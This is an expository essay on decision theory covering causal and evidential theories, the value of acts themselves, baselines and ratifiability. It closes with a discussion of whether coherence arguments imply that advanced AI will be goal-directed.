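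Joyce's own theorem also assumes some overlap between suppositions, but two suppositions may be connected through others. An agent who supposes neither the asteroid nor the peace can still rank outcomes as bad as the asteroid against outcomes as good as the peace, which is enough to put the two suppositions on the same scale.

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) lets agents have preferences about conditional possibilities as well as ordinary facts. He derives the main claims of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey as special cases.

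## Can causal theories count the value of doing the act itself?

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that causal decision theory, taken literally, can't count the value of doing the act itself. Gallow sets out Hedden's example and answers it. Someone has an hour before dinner and can either go for a walk or sit at home. They would like a walk and would rather have cake than jello for dessert, and they care about nothing else. The cook has already made dinner, so walking won't affect which dessert they get.

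They should obviously go for the walk, since it is one of the things they want. But taking the walk *constitutes* getting that thing rather than causing it. On a theory that counted only what an act causes, walking and sitting would be equally good, because the dessert is the same either way.

Hedden prefers to ask what would be the case if the agent did the act. If the person went for a walk, they would be going for a walk, so the value of the walk itself counts. He calls this *counterfactual decision theory* and considers it better than causal decision theory, although he favors Gibbard and Harper's formula.

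Gallow replies by doing the sum with Lewis's formula. There are four worlds, each with a probability of 1/4. Walking and getting cake is worth 4, walking and getting jello 2, sitting and getting cake 2, and sitting and getting jello 0. Neither act changes the chance of cake, so the two desserts can serve as the dependency hypotheses:

| | Cake (0.5) | Jello (0.5) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4 | 2 | 3 |
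| Sit | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Walking comes out 2 ahead because the formula values "walk and cake" and "walk and jello", and the walk is part of both.

Lewis does exclude the act from the states in the columns. He defines causal dependence so that one event can depend on another only if the two are distinct, with no part in common, and the walk isn't distinct from itself. But an outcome consists of both an act and a state, and only the state has to be distinct from the act.

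### What a dependency hypothesis can include

Hedden has a more technical reason for expecting Lewis's theory to fail. He takes dependency hypotheses to be complete propositions about how things might be in ways that don't depend causally on what the agent does. Walking doesn't depend causally on walking, so a dependency hypothesis K could include "the person goes for a walk". Sitting would contradict that hypothesis, so V(sit & K) would be undefined. Similarly, V(walk & K) would be undefined for any K that included sitting. Neither act would then have a utility, and Lewis's theory would give no advice.

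Gallow thinks Hedden has conflated two definitions, neither of which has this result. Skyrms's hypotheses list factors outside the agent's influence, while Lewis's describe how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. "There will be cake whatever I do" is a hypothesis of Lewis's kind. "I go for a walk" isn't, because it doesn't describe how anything depends on the agent's choice. Lewis also wrote in a later postscript that he had assumed every option was compatible with every dependency hypothesis. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* likewise says that Lewis's hypotheses are causally independent of the choice and describe the agent's influence over what it cares about. Hedden's version has only the first of these features.

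Skyrms's definition is easier to attack. Gallow writes that how you choose is certainly not outside your influence. This is true in the everyday sense that people control what they do, which is the sense Skyrms needs. But if influence holds only between distinct things, as causal dependence does for Lewis, then an act doesn't influence itself.

Gallow also concedes that Lewis's phrase "the things the agent cares about" seems to presuppose that the agent doesn't care which act it does. Our walker does care, and no dependency hypothesis can describe how the walk depends causally on itself, so Lewis's definition of a dependency hypothesis fits the walker badly. That doesn't change what the theory recommends, because the formula includes the value of the walk in V(A & K).

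Sobel's causal theory may actually fail to count the value of the walk itself. As Schwarz notes, it counts a result only if the result is a causal consequence of the act or would be the case anyway. Suppose the person is in fact going to stay at home. The walk isn't a causal consequence of itself, and it isn't going to happen anyway, so Sobel's condition, read strictly, leaves it out.

Against the other theories, Hedden's objection holds only as a criticism of slogans. People often summarize causal decision theory as the advice to choose acts with good effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden shows that this is not completely accurate, and that the guiding idea is to choose acts that would have good outcomes. Gallow agrees that the slogan can fail when people care about their acts for their own sake. But his own summary, that agents should care only about things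 they can causally affect, has the same problem if taken literally. Under both Hedden's formula and Lewis's, the person should go for a walk, so in this case the two philosophers disagree only about how to describe the theory.

### How much belongs in an outcome?

Gallow's reply requires outcomes to include the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three views of what an outcome is: a whole possible world, everything that comes after the act, or only the act's causal consequences. It reports that Gibbard and Harper raised the possibility of limiting outcomes to causal consequences, which would make the theory easier to apply. But the encyclopedia warns that outcomes must still include every relevant consideration. If someone dislikes taking risks, for example, each outcome of a gamble must include the risk they took, even if they win.

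A promise that does nobody any good is a harder test. Suppose a woman promised a friend that she would read a poem aloud on the anniversary of the friend's death. The friend has died, nobody else knows about the promise, and nobody will hear the reading. Keeping her word has a utility of 3 for the woman, and the effort of reading has a utility of −1.

If outcomes are whole worlds, reading the poem is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and staying silent is worth 0, so she should read it.

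If outcomes include only effects, reading the poem and staying silent are both worth 0 to her. Reading makes some sound and perhaps leaves her throat dry, but she doesn't care about either. It doesn't *cause* her to keep her promise, because reading the poem is keeping the promise. Her effort also isn't counted, since it is part of the reading and not a result of it.

If outcomes include everything after the act, whether a causal theory can count the act's own value depends on whether outcomes include facts about the past. The next morning, it will be true that she kept her promise. Counting this fact gives the right answer, but only by including the act in the outcome in the past tense, much as Savage's agent can include "having lied". If we count only the reading's lasting effects, such as her memory of it, then keeping the promise would matter less if she were going to forget the whole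 evening, though she may well think it matters just as much.

Whole worlds also include what happened *before* the act, and this case needs that as well. Suppose the woman is only 80% sure that she ever made the promise. She can't influence whether she did, so we can use it to divide up the possibilities:

| | She promised (0.8) | She didn't (0.2) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the poem | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
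| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the poem is worth 2 to her if she made the promise and −1 if she didn't, although she reads the same words in the same way. Karni gives each action a single number, so his theory can't represent both values. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas can, because they assign values to the act together with the circumstances, and Jeffrey's and Joyce's can because they assign values to the worlds themselves. Gibbard and Harper's can too, provided that outcomes aren't limited to the act's effects. Savage can make "kept her promise" a consequence, but his constant acts would then include one in which she keeps a promise even in states where she never made one.

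### What can safely be left out

No one could consider everything in a whole world, so it would help to know what we can ignore. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hajek asks how an action's consequences differ from things that merely happen later. One answer he considers is that the consequences are the things that would not have happened if the agent had acted differently.

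By that test, the woman's keeping her promise is a consequence of reading the poem, because she would not have kept it by staying silent. The walk is a consequence of going for a walk, but the dessert is not, so we can leave it out. Walking is then worth 2 and sitting 0, instead of 3 and 1, and the difference is still 2. Gibbard and Harper's narrowing would have gone wrong by leaving out something that differs between the options just because the act doesn't cause it.

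Hajek warns that this notion of a consequence has the same problems as statements about what would have happened otherwise. Also, we can ignore the dessert only because a walk adds 2 to the value of the evening whichever dessert follows. If the person enjoyed walking more with cake to come, the chance of cake would affect how much the walk was worth.

### Adding up basic desires

Weirich (2015), in *Models of Decision-Making*, approaches the same difficulty differently. Evaluating entire worlds requires calculations far beyond an ordinary person's ability, so he divides options into parts and evaluates those. He suggests that an option's value comes mainly from the agent's *basic intrinsic desires and aversions*, which concern things the agent wants or dislikes for their own sake and not because of some further desire.

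The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone with just two such desires, for health, worth 4, and for wisdom, worth 8. An act is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds: both health and wisdom (12), health alone (4), wisdom alone (8), or neither (0). Averaging over the worlds gives

0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.

We can also go through the desires one at a time. If the agent did the act, the chance of health would be 0.5 and so would the chance of wisdom, which gives

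0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.

The second method needs only one term for each desire. With ten independent desires, there would be ten terms instead of 1,024 worlds.

This method allows desires for acts as well as for results. The walker has a desire for a walk and a desire for cake, each worth 2. Walking is certain to satisfy the first and has an even chance of satisfying the second, so it is worth 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Sitting is worth 0 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. These are Gallow's figures again. For the woman who is 80% sure of her promise, reading the poem is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, as before. The method treats a desire to keep one's promises the same way as a desire for health.

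The two methods agree only if the value of a world is the sum of the values of the desires it satisfies. Schwarz's student seems to break this rule, because studying cost 4 after a pass but 6 after a fail. We can repair the sum by giving the student an aversion of 4 to studying and a separate aversion of 2 to *wasted* effort. Passing is worth 5 and failing −2, as they were without study. With an 0.8 chance of passing, studying is then worth

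0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) − 4 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.8,

which matches the earlier result. Disliking wasted effort is a natural enough attitude. But the same trick would work for any utilities at all if we kept adding desires for particular combinations of things, and the list of desires could end up as long as the list of worlds. Weirich's method saves work only for people whose basic desires are few and mostly independent.

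### Who does the act, and how

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is how things end up, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process of choosing. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argues that people's preferences may depend on this process, including who does the choosing. For instance, someone might enjoy a walk they chose to take but resent the same walk if a doctor had ordered it, even though they would get the same exercise.

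The woman promised to read the poem herself. If a neighbor happened to read it aloud that evening instead, the culmination outcome would be the same, because someone would have read the poem, but she wouldn't have kept her promise. The comprehensive outcomes would differ, because they include who read the poem and whether she chose to.

How someone brings about a result may also matter. In *Intrinsic Values and Reasons for Action*, Wedgwood (2009) compares two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. In one, you divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, you blow up the trolley with a grenade, and the shrapnel kills a bystander. In both cases, five people live and you cause one death without intending it. Wedgwood thinks you are more involved in the death when you use the grenade, because you create a new threat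 instead of redirecting an existing one. He also thinks people are more involved in what they intend than in what they merely foresee.

On his view, this involvement magnifies the value of a consequence, whether good or bad. Suppose, for illustration, that the death is worth −10 and using the grenade doubles its weight. The death would then count for −10 with the side track and −20 with the grenade. Describing the outcome only as "five live and one dies" would leave out this difference, even if the description added that you caused the death.

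If reading the poem has no valuable consequences, magnifying the value of consequences can't help the woman, because doubling zero still gives zero. But Wedgwood counts as a consequence, roughly, any state of affairs that will obtain if the agent takes the course of action, and this includes the woman's keeping her promise. So he is willing to attach value only to states of affairs, and he thinks opponents of consequentialism gain nothing by resisting this. Whenever an act is valuable, we can instead value the state of affairs in which the agent does it.

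## Is an act worth the change it makes?

The causal formulas measure how good things would be if the agent did an act. In everyday speech, people more often credit an act with the change it makes. This can mean the difference between how things were before the act and how they are afterwards, or between how they are afterwards and how they would have been without the act.

Suppose a pipe bursts in a kitchen. If the owner does nothing, things will get worse by 10. If the owner plugs the leak, some water will still get in, and things will get worse by 2. The change from before the act to after it is then −2, but plugging the leak makes a difference of +8 compared with doing nothing. The change can also be positive when the difference is negative. If a patient would have improved by 10 without a drug but improves by only 6 with it, the change is +6 and the drug makes a difference of −4.

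An owner who acted only when the change was positive would let the kitchen flood. We can still measure change from the state before the act. The owner's mistake is to compare the −2 for plugging with zero instead of with the −10 for doing nothing. Plugging is better than doing nothing by 8 on either measure.

### Why a fixed baseline cancels out

The *baseline* is the situation we measure from. Suppose its value is the same number, c, whichever act we are evaluating. Then for any two acts A and B,

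[U(A) − c] − [U(B) − c] = U(A) − U(B).

The c cancels out when we compare two acts, so the acts keep their order and the distances between them. The same proof works for Jeffrey's V. Subtracting c only moves the zero point of the scale, and Wedgwood notes in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that this point is arbitrary.

If we subtract the value of the certain proposition, as Jeffrey did for news values, the student's 7 and 3 become 2 and −2 when the student is 50% likely to study, and 0.4 and −3.6 when the student is 90% likely to. Studying is better by 4 either way. A causal theorist might prefer to subtract the value of doing nothing. If not studying counts as doing nothing, studying is worth 4 and not studying is worth 0. We don't have to decide what "doing nothing" means, because the answer can't affect the choice.

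The difference of 4 already includes the effort of studying, since that effort would not otherwise have happened. So an agent can value acts by the difference they make and still care about the acts themselves.

The baseline can even vary from state to state. In Newcomb's problem, the baseline could be the value of the opaque box's contents, which is 1,000,000 in one state and 0 in the other. Taking one box then gains nothing in either state, and taking both gains 1,000. If b(K) is the baseline in state K, a causal theorist subtracts the same number, the sum of P(K) × b(K), from the expected utility of every act, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, points out that only the differences between acts *within* a state affect what causal theory recommends.

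This kind of baseline doesn't cancel out of V, because evidential theorists use P(K | A), which varies with the act. With our 90% accurate predictor, we would subtract 900,000 from V(one box) and 100,000 from V(both boxes). That leaves 0 and 1,000, so taking both boxes now has the higher value.

Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, gives a simpler case in which the choice makes no difference. Two boxes each contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 if it expected the agent to take the right. The agent is certain that the prediction is correct, so V is 100 for the left box and 10 for the right. But U is the same for both, for example 55 if the agent is equally likely to take either. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think this a waste of money, whatever they contained. Gallow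 thinks the left box is tempting because people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over the world. He accepts that this won't convince everyone.

### Causing a result without making a difference to it

Hedden gives another case in which what an act causes is not the same as the difference it makes. You want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. Throwing takes some effort.

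Suppose the broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort of throwing is worth −1. The window will break whether or not you throw, so throwing is worth 9, not throwing is worth 10, and you shouldn't throw. But if you do throw, your throw *causes* the window to break. Someone who valued each act by the good results it caused, minus the effort, would give throwing 10 − 1 = 9 and not throwing 0, and would wrongly choose to throw.

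Hedden grants that every existing version of causal decision theory gives the right advice here, but he objects that this advice departs from the slogan about choosing acts with good effects. Gallow answers that "cause" covers two relations. One holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window. The other is *influence*, or whether one thing depends on another. Whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. Gallow thinks influence matters for choice, while the first relation matters for responsibility, since if you throw, you are to blame for the window and should pay for it. He admits that Skyrms and Lewis sometimes wrote as though they meant the first relation, but says they usually wrote about influence and control.

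If you would enjoy breaking the window yourself, your enjoyment would count too, as with the walk before dinner. An enjoyment worth 3 would raise the value of throwing to 12.

### When the baseline depends on the act

So far, no baseline has changed what causal theory recommends. That changes if we evaluate each act using the evidence that doing it would provide. We can write U(B given A) for the utility that B would have if the agent learned that it was going to do A:

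U(B given A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × V(B & K).

Jeffrey used this idea in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, hoping to get the right answer in Newcomb's problem without giving up his framework. He proposed that agents choose only *ratifiable* acts, meaning acts that still look best once the agent has chosen them. Jeffrey didn't define this precisely, but Skyrms defines an act A as ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every alternative B. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it is better by 1,000 whichever act the agent has settled on.

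Strictly requiring ratifiability can lead to bad choices. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow discusses a case of Skyrms's with three shells. The first always has $1 under it. If an infallible predictor expected the agent to choose the first shell, there is nothing under the others. If it expected the second, there is $9 under the second and $10 under the third, and if it expected the third, the amounts are swapped. Only the first shell is ratifiable, because anyone who chooses the second or third knows that the other has a dollar more. But choosing the first shell yields $1, while choosing either of the others yields $9.

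Gallow and the philosopher David Barnett therefore ask *how far* an act falls short of being ratifiable. In a choice between A and B, they give A the score

U(A given A) − U(B given A),

and they give B the corresponding score, U(B given B) − U(A given B). The agent should choose the act with the higher score. Each score measures how much better an act would be than its alternative, judged on the evidence that the agent does that act. The baselines are now U(B given A) for A and U(A given B) for B. These can differ, so they don't cancel.

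The philosopher Andy Egan's best-known case shows why this matters. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths, but not at the cost of its own life:

| | Agent is a psychopath | Agent isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The agent thinks it has a 0.05 chance of being a psychopath. But it also thinks that almost nobody else would press such a button, so the chance given that it presses is 0.9. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so causal theory uses the 0.05:

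U(press) = 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5.

Refraining is worth 0, so causal theory favors pressing. Egan thinks this is plainly wrong, since an agent who presses should expect to die.

Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will refrain, so that the chance given refraining is also about 0.05. The graded rule then gives

- pressing: [0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10] − 0 = −89;
- refraining: 0 − 4.5 = −4.5.

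Neither act is ratifiable, but refraining falls short by much less, so the agent should refrain. Evidential theory also favors refraining, because V is −89 for pressing and 0 for refraining. But in Newcomb's problem, the graded rule gives −1,000 for taking one box and +1,000 for taking both. The rule's main attraction is that it agrees with causal theory in Newcomb's problem and with evidential theory in the button case.

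The graded rule also counts an act's intrinsic value. If pressing the button had an intrinsic value of −1 for the agent, the scores would become −90 for pressing and −3.5 for refraining.

### Deliberating for longer

Defenders of causal theory can reply that the agent with the 4.5 stopped deliberating too early. As the agent becomes more inclined to press, it gains evidence that it is a psychopath. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) notes that deliberation alone can produce new information, and that a stable decision may then be hard to find.

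If p is the agent's probability of pressing, then U(press) = 4.5 − 93.5p, which is 0 when p is about 0.048. Pressing looks better than refraining when p is lower than that, and worse when p is higher. Skyrms, Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius think that the agent should keep deliberating until it reaches an *equilibrium*, where all the acts it might still do are equally good and no other act is better. But in decisions with several equilibria, Skyrms's and Joyce's advice can depend on how likely each act seemed at the start, while Arntzenius ranks some equilibria above others.

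The button case has only one equilibrium, at p = 0.048. At that point, causal theory no longer favors pressing, which answers part of Egan's objection, but it doesn't favor refraining either. On a simple version of the view in Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, an act is rational if some equilibrium gives it a probability above zero, so pressing counts as rational. Anyone who thinks pressing is clearly a mistake will want a theory that favors refraining.

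Gallow objects to having to wait for the evidence. In one of his examples, Death has predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in that city. If the agent goes to Aleppo, the chance that Death is there is 0.6. If the agent goes to Damascus, it is 0.9. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Causal theory favors Aleppo until the agent is more than 80% likely to go there, and then it favors Damascus. Gallow finds this strange because the agent could have foreseen, before deciding, what choosing Aleppo would reveal. The graded rule uses that information from the start and gives −2 for Aleppo and −8 for Damascus, so it recommends Aleppo.

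### Benchmarks and longer menus

Wedgwood proposes a similar rule. In each state, he measures an act's value from a *benchmark*, which for two acts is the average of their values. He then weights the results by the probability of each state given the act. For the button, the benchmark is −50 if the agent is a psychopath and 5 if it isn't:

- pressing: 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5;
- refraining: 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.25.

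With two acts, each is half as far from the average as it is from the other. These scores are therefore half the graded scores, and the rules always agree.

With more acts, averaging causes trouble, as Wedgwood himself shows. Suppose an agent must take one of two boxes from an infallible predictor:

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | 100 | 1,000 |
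| Take right | 120 | 500 |

Measured from the average of the two boxes, left scores −10 and right −250, so the agent should take left. But an agent also has countless terrible options, such as giving all its money to a politician it despises. Suppose including these lowers the average to about −100,000 in both states. Left then scores 100,100 and right 100,500, so the agent should take right. Because the average is now the same in every state, subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking, which is the same as evidential decision theory's.

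An agent shouldn't change its choice just because an insane option is also available. Wedgwood considers other benchmarks, including the best available result in each state, which turns the scores into measures of *regret*. Dreadful options can't affect that benchmark, and the left box still scores higher, at −20 against −500. Even the verdict in the original case is open to dispute, since Wedgwood reports that many philosophers he asked didn't share his preference for the left box.

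Barnett avoids the benchmark by comparing acts two at a time, but the resulting preferences can form a cycle. In Gallow's example with three boxes, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80 and R beats P by 15. Gallow's solution comes from a method for counting votes. The agent accepts the comparisons from largest to smallest and drops any that would complete a cycle. Here the agent drops the comparison between R and P, which leaves P first, Q second and R third.

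This method sometimes selects an act that is worse than another *in every state*. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to point to. It is always right about agents who point with their left hand, but no better than chance about those who use their right. Using the right hand costs $1. Whatever the predictor has done, pointing to a given box with the left hand pays $1 more than pointing to it with the right. But agents who use their left hand get nothing, and those who use their right have an even chance of $100. Gallow's method favors the right hand, and he thinks this is correct. Many causal theorists will see this as a reason to reject his method, since they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so is better in every state.

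In another of Gallow's unstable decisions, the agent chooses one of three boxes. One is safe and always contains $40, and the other two are risky. If the predictor expected the agent to take a risky box, it left that box empty and put $100 in the other risky box. If it expected the agent to take the safe box, it put $40 in each risky box. Whichever box the agent takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected that choice and a 10% chance that it expected each of the others. An undecided agent should expect about $47 from each risky box, so causal theory favors taking one. But an agent who takes a risky box should then expect only $14. Gallow's method favors the safe box. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies to objections of this kind that causal theory recommends the gamble only to agents who are neutral about risk. A causal theorist can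 allow agents to be risk-averse and choose the safe box, or can argue that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that favors the safe box.

### Can it be wrong to choose what you know is best?

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that the graded rule conflicts with the platitude that you may choose an option you know to be your best.

His objection uses a version of Skyrms's friendly demon. Amelia must take one of two envelopes, and she is certain that her fairy godfather has correctly predicted which. If he predicted the first, he put $1 in it. If he predicted the second, he put $2 in it. He left the other envelope empty. The graded rule gives the first envelope a score of 1 − 0 = 1 and the second 2 − 0 = 2, so it requires her to take the second. Suppose she knows that she will take the first. Then she knows that it contains $1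 and that the second is empty, yet the rule still forbids her to take the first.

Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, accepts that the graded rule violates the platitude, and argues that causal theory and Spencer's own theory do too. Suppose Casey faces the same kind of choice, but with $1 in the first envelope or $100 in the second. He is 99% confident that he will take the first. Assume that this is enough for him to know it, so he knows that the first envelope is better. But its expected utility is only 0.99, while the second's is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so both theories require him to take the second. Gallow compares this to insurance, which can be worth buying even if you know that you won't need it.

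Casey's case works only if people can know things without being certain of them. If Casey were certain that he would take the first envelope, causal theory would tell him to take it. Gallow replies that if Amelia were certain, the graded rule might give her no advice, because probabilities given that she takes the second envelope might be undefined. But those probabilities are still defined if we treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Jeffrey did in his example about the gene. The graded rule would then tell Amelia to take an envelope she is certain is empty. In that version, Spencer's objection counts against the graded rule, not causal theory.

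### The cost of stable advice

The graded rule's advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act. Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it can rank all the acts using only their values in each state and the probabilities of the states given each act. He proves that no plausible stable theory can satisfy a causal version of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two acts are equally rational supposing that a condition the agent can't influence is false, she can compare them just by supposing it is true.

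His proof assumes that risk-neutral agents treat an even chance of $100 like a certain $50. It also assumes that an act is irrational if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of every alternative. Both assumptions are modest. Evidential theory is also stable, so it violates the principle too.

We can see the graded rule do so if we change the story about Death. Suppose Death is either working or on holiday. If he is working, he is certain to be waiting wherever the agent goes. If he is on holiday, the agent survives in either city. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether Death is on holiday, but it is evidence about whether he is. The chance that he is on holiday is 0.5 if the agent goes to Aleppo and 0 if the agent goes to Damascus.

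If Death is working, the cities are equally good choices by symmetry, and if he is on holiday, the agent survives in both. By the sure-thing principle, the agent should therefore be indifferent. But the graded rule gives 5 − 10 = −5 for Aleppo and 0 − 10 = −10 for Damascus. Aleppo scores higher only because going there is a sign that the choice may not matter. Gallow accepts this kind of result and gives up the principle. Ordinary causal theory is compatible with the principle, because a state in which both acts do equally well doesn't affect the comparison, just as a fixed baseline doesn't.

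## If acts can carry utility, does the theory still rule anything out?

People use expected utility theory to show that some choices are mistakes. But if an agent may value any feature of its acts, it can seem that no choice is ever a mistake, because we can always find utilities that the choice maximizes.

Any pattern of behaviour that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of earlier events can be made to maximise expected utility. A complete history of the world *fits* the pattern if the agent does what the pattern prescribes at every point. The utility function assigns 1 to every history that fits and 0 to every other history. An agent who follows the pattern ends up in a fitting history however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum. Any behaviour with some chance of departing from the pattern has a lower expected utility. This method works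 equally well for a careful investor and for a robot that twitches on the floor. Even more simply, assigning 0 to every history makes all behaviour optimal.

The recipe can also excuse choices that look inconsistent. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates inconsistency with pizza toppings. To fill in its example, suppose a customer prefers pineapple to mushrooms, mushrooms to onions, and onions to pineapple. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because pineapple would need a higher number than itself. The customer would pay a cent to swap mushrooms for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onions, and a third to swap onions for mushrooms, ending up with the original topping and three cents less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses such cases as a way to show that cyclic preferences are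 irrational.

Suppose the customer values all three toppings equally but enjoys making these particular swaps. If each swap is worth 2 cents to the customer for its own sake, the customer pays 3 cents for 6 cents' worth of enjoyment, which is consistent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the more familiar example of a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The airline hasn't tricked the traveller, who may have wanted to spend some time in Paris.

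### From consistency to goals

This matters because some researchers argue that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, meaning it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. They reason that a capable agent would avoid losses like the customer's, and that an agent who avoids all such losses must be maximizing expected utility.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that this can't establish goal-directedness, because all behaviour maximizes the expectation of some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The twitching robot, for example, isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. Shah concluded that an argument for goals needs another premise, such as one about what people will want to build. He wasn't predicting that AI systems will lack goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound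 but objects that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

The missing premise might be a limit on what utilities can be about. If they can depend only on the customer's topping and remaining money at each moment, the three swaps are again a pure loss. But this limit excludes some sensible aims. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and nobody could tell from the state of the world in the final year whether that had happened.

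A looser limit lets utilities depend on whole histories, but only on features that some agent could plausibly care about. Nobody is likely to care whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so we would count both as the same outcome, and no utility function could then favor the exact sequence that occurred. This makes the theory informative, but only because we assume something about what agents care about. Shah's point was that we need some such assumption.

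Simplicity gives another reason to discount the robot's supposed utilities. An agent that makes thirty yes-or-no choices, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones, could face more than a billion different situations. Describing a pattern of choices with no regularity would take a separate entry for each situation, while "wants as much money as possible" is far shorter. An observer choosing between explanations has reason to prefer the short one, and an agent with limited memory couldn't store the long one. However, some utilities for acts are also very simple, such as those of an agent that only wants to choose whichever option has the label "A". Simplicity is therefore a reason to doubt arbitrary lists of utilities for acts, but not the general idea that agents can value acts.

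### Pressure towards consistency

Grace objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, but what matters is how likely different kinds of behaviour are. She also thinks that behaviour can look consistent when the agent isn't. An observer can always invent utilities that fit the behaviour, but the agent's actual preferences may be quite different and may conflict with each other.

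She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership without the morning classes that justified the upgrade. If the program likes agreeing to things, it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

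Grace describes three ways such reasons might take effect. An agent may correct its own preferences, its makers may correct them, or more consistent agents may outcompete it. She expects the corrections to be small. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue roughly its old aims more effectively. By contrast, an agent that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already consistent, so it has no such reason to change.

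This is a plausible account of agents that already have preferences, but Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent. It is also hard to define a preference inside an agent. She tentatively suggests it is something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This definition again depends on behaviour, but it requires much more than a single sequence of actions, and the twitching robot wouldn't meet it.

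### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges an earlier step in the argument. He argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility will make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards, although writers on AI often cite theorems for this claim. The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't prove that violating an axiom leads to a loss.

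He mainly challenges *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options, an agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference even with the extra dollar, they have a *preferential gap*, and no single utility scale can represent their preferences.

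An agent with a gap can avoid trading its way to a loss by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent prefers the egg to the same egg with a scratch, but has a gap between the album and either egg. Without the policy, it could give up the perfect egg for the album and then the album for the scratched egg, ending up with something worse than it had at the start. Under the policy, it would keep the album. Since it doesn't prefer the scratched egg to the album, it never has to act against its preferences.

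One could object that the perfect egg is no longer available at the second choice, so the agent has no reason to let it affect the decision. Thornley replies that he is asking what capable artificial agents might do, not what rationality requires. An agent could follow his policy whether or not it had a good reason to.

Thornley describes agents that don't maximize expected utility. This is compatible with Shah's claim that all behaviour maximizes it, because Thornley is talking about an agent's preferences and Shah about the utilities an observer can fit to its behaviour. The general recipe would assign utilities even to an agent with gaps in its preferences, but those utilities wouldn't be the agent's own.

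### When are two outcomes different?

Philosophers had been debating the same problem for decades. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains an example from Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. He explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. We can therefore split staying home into two outcomes:

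| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay home when the alternative was Rome | 3 |
| Go to Rome | 2 |
| Go mountaineering | 1 |
| Stay home when the alternative was mountaineering | 0 |

All three of Maurice's choices now maximize utility. But if we may always split outcomes like this, no set of choices can be cyclic, and the requirement to avoid cycles rules nothing out. Broome proposed two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction but require agents to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Either way, Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about looking like a coward.

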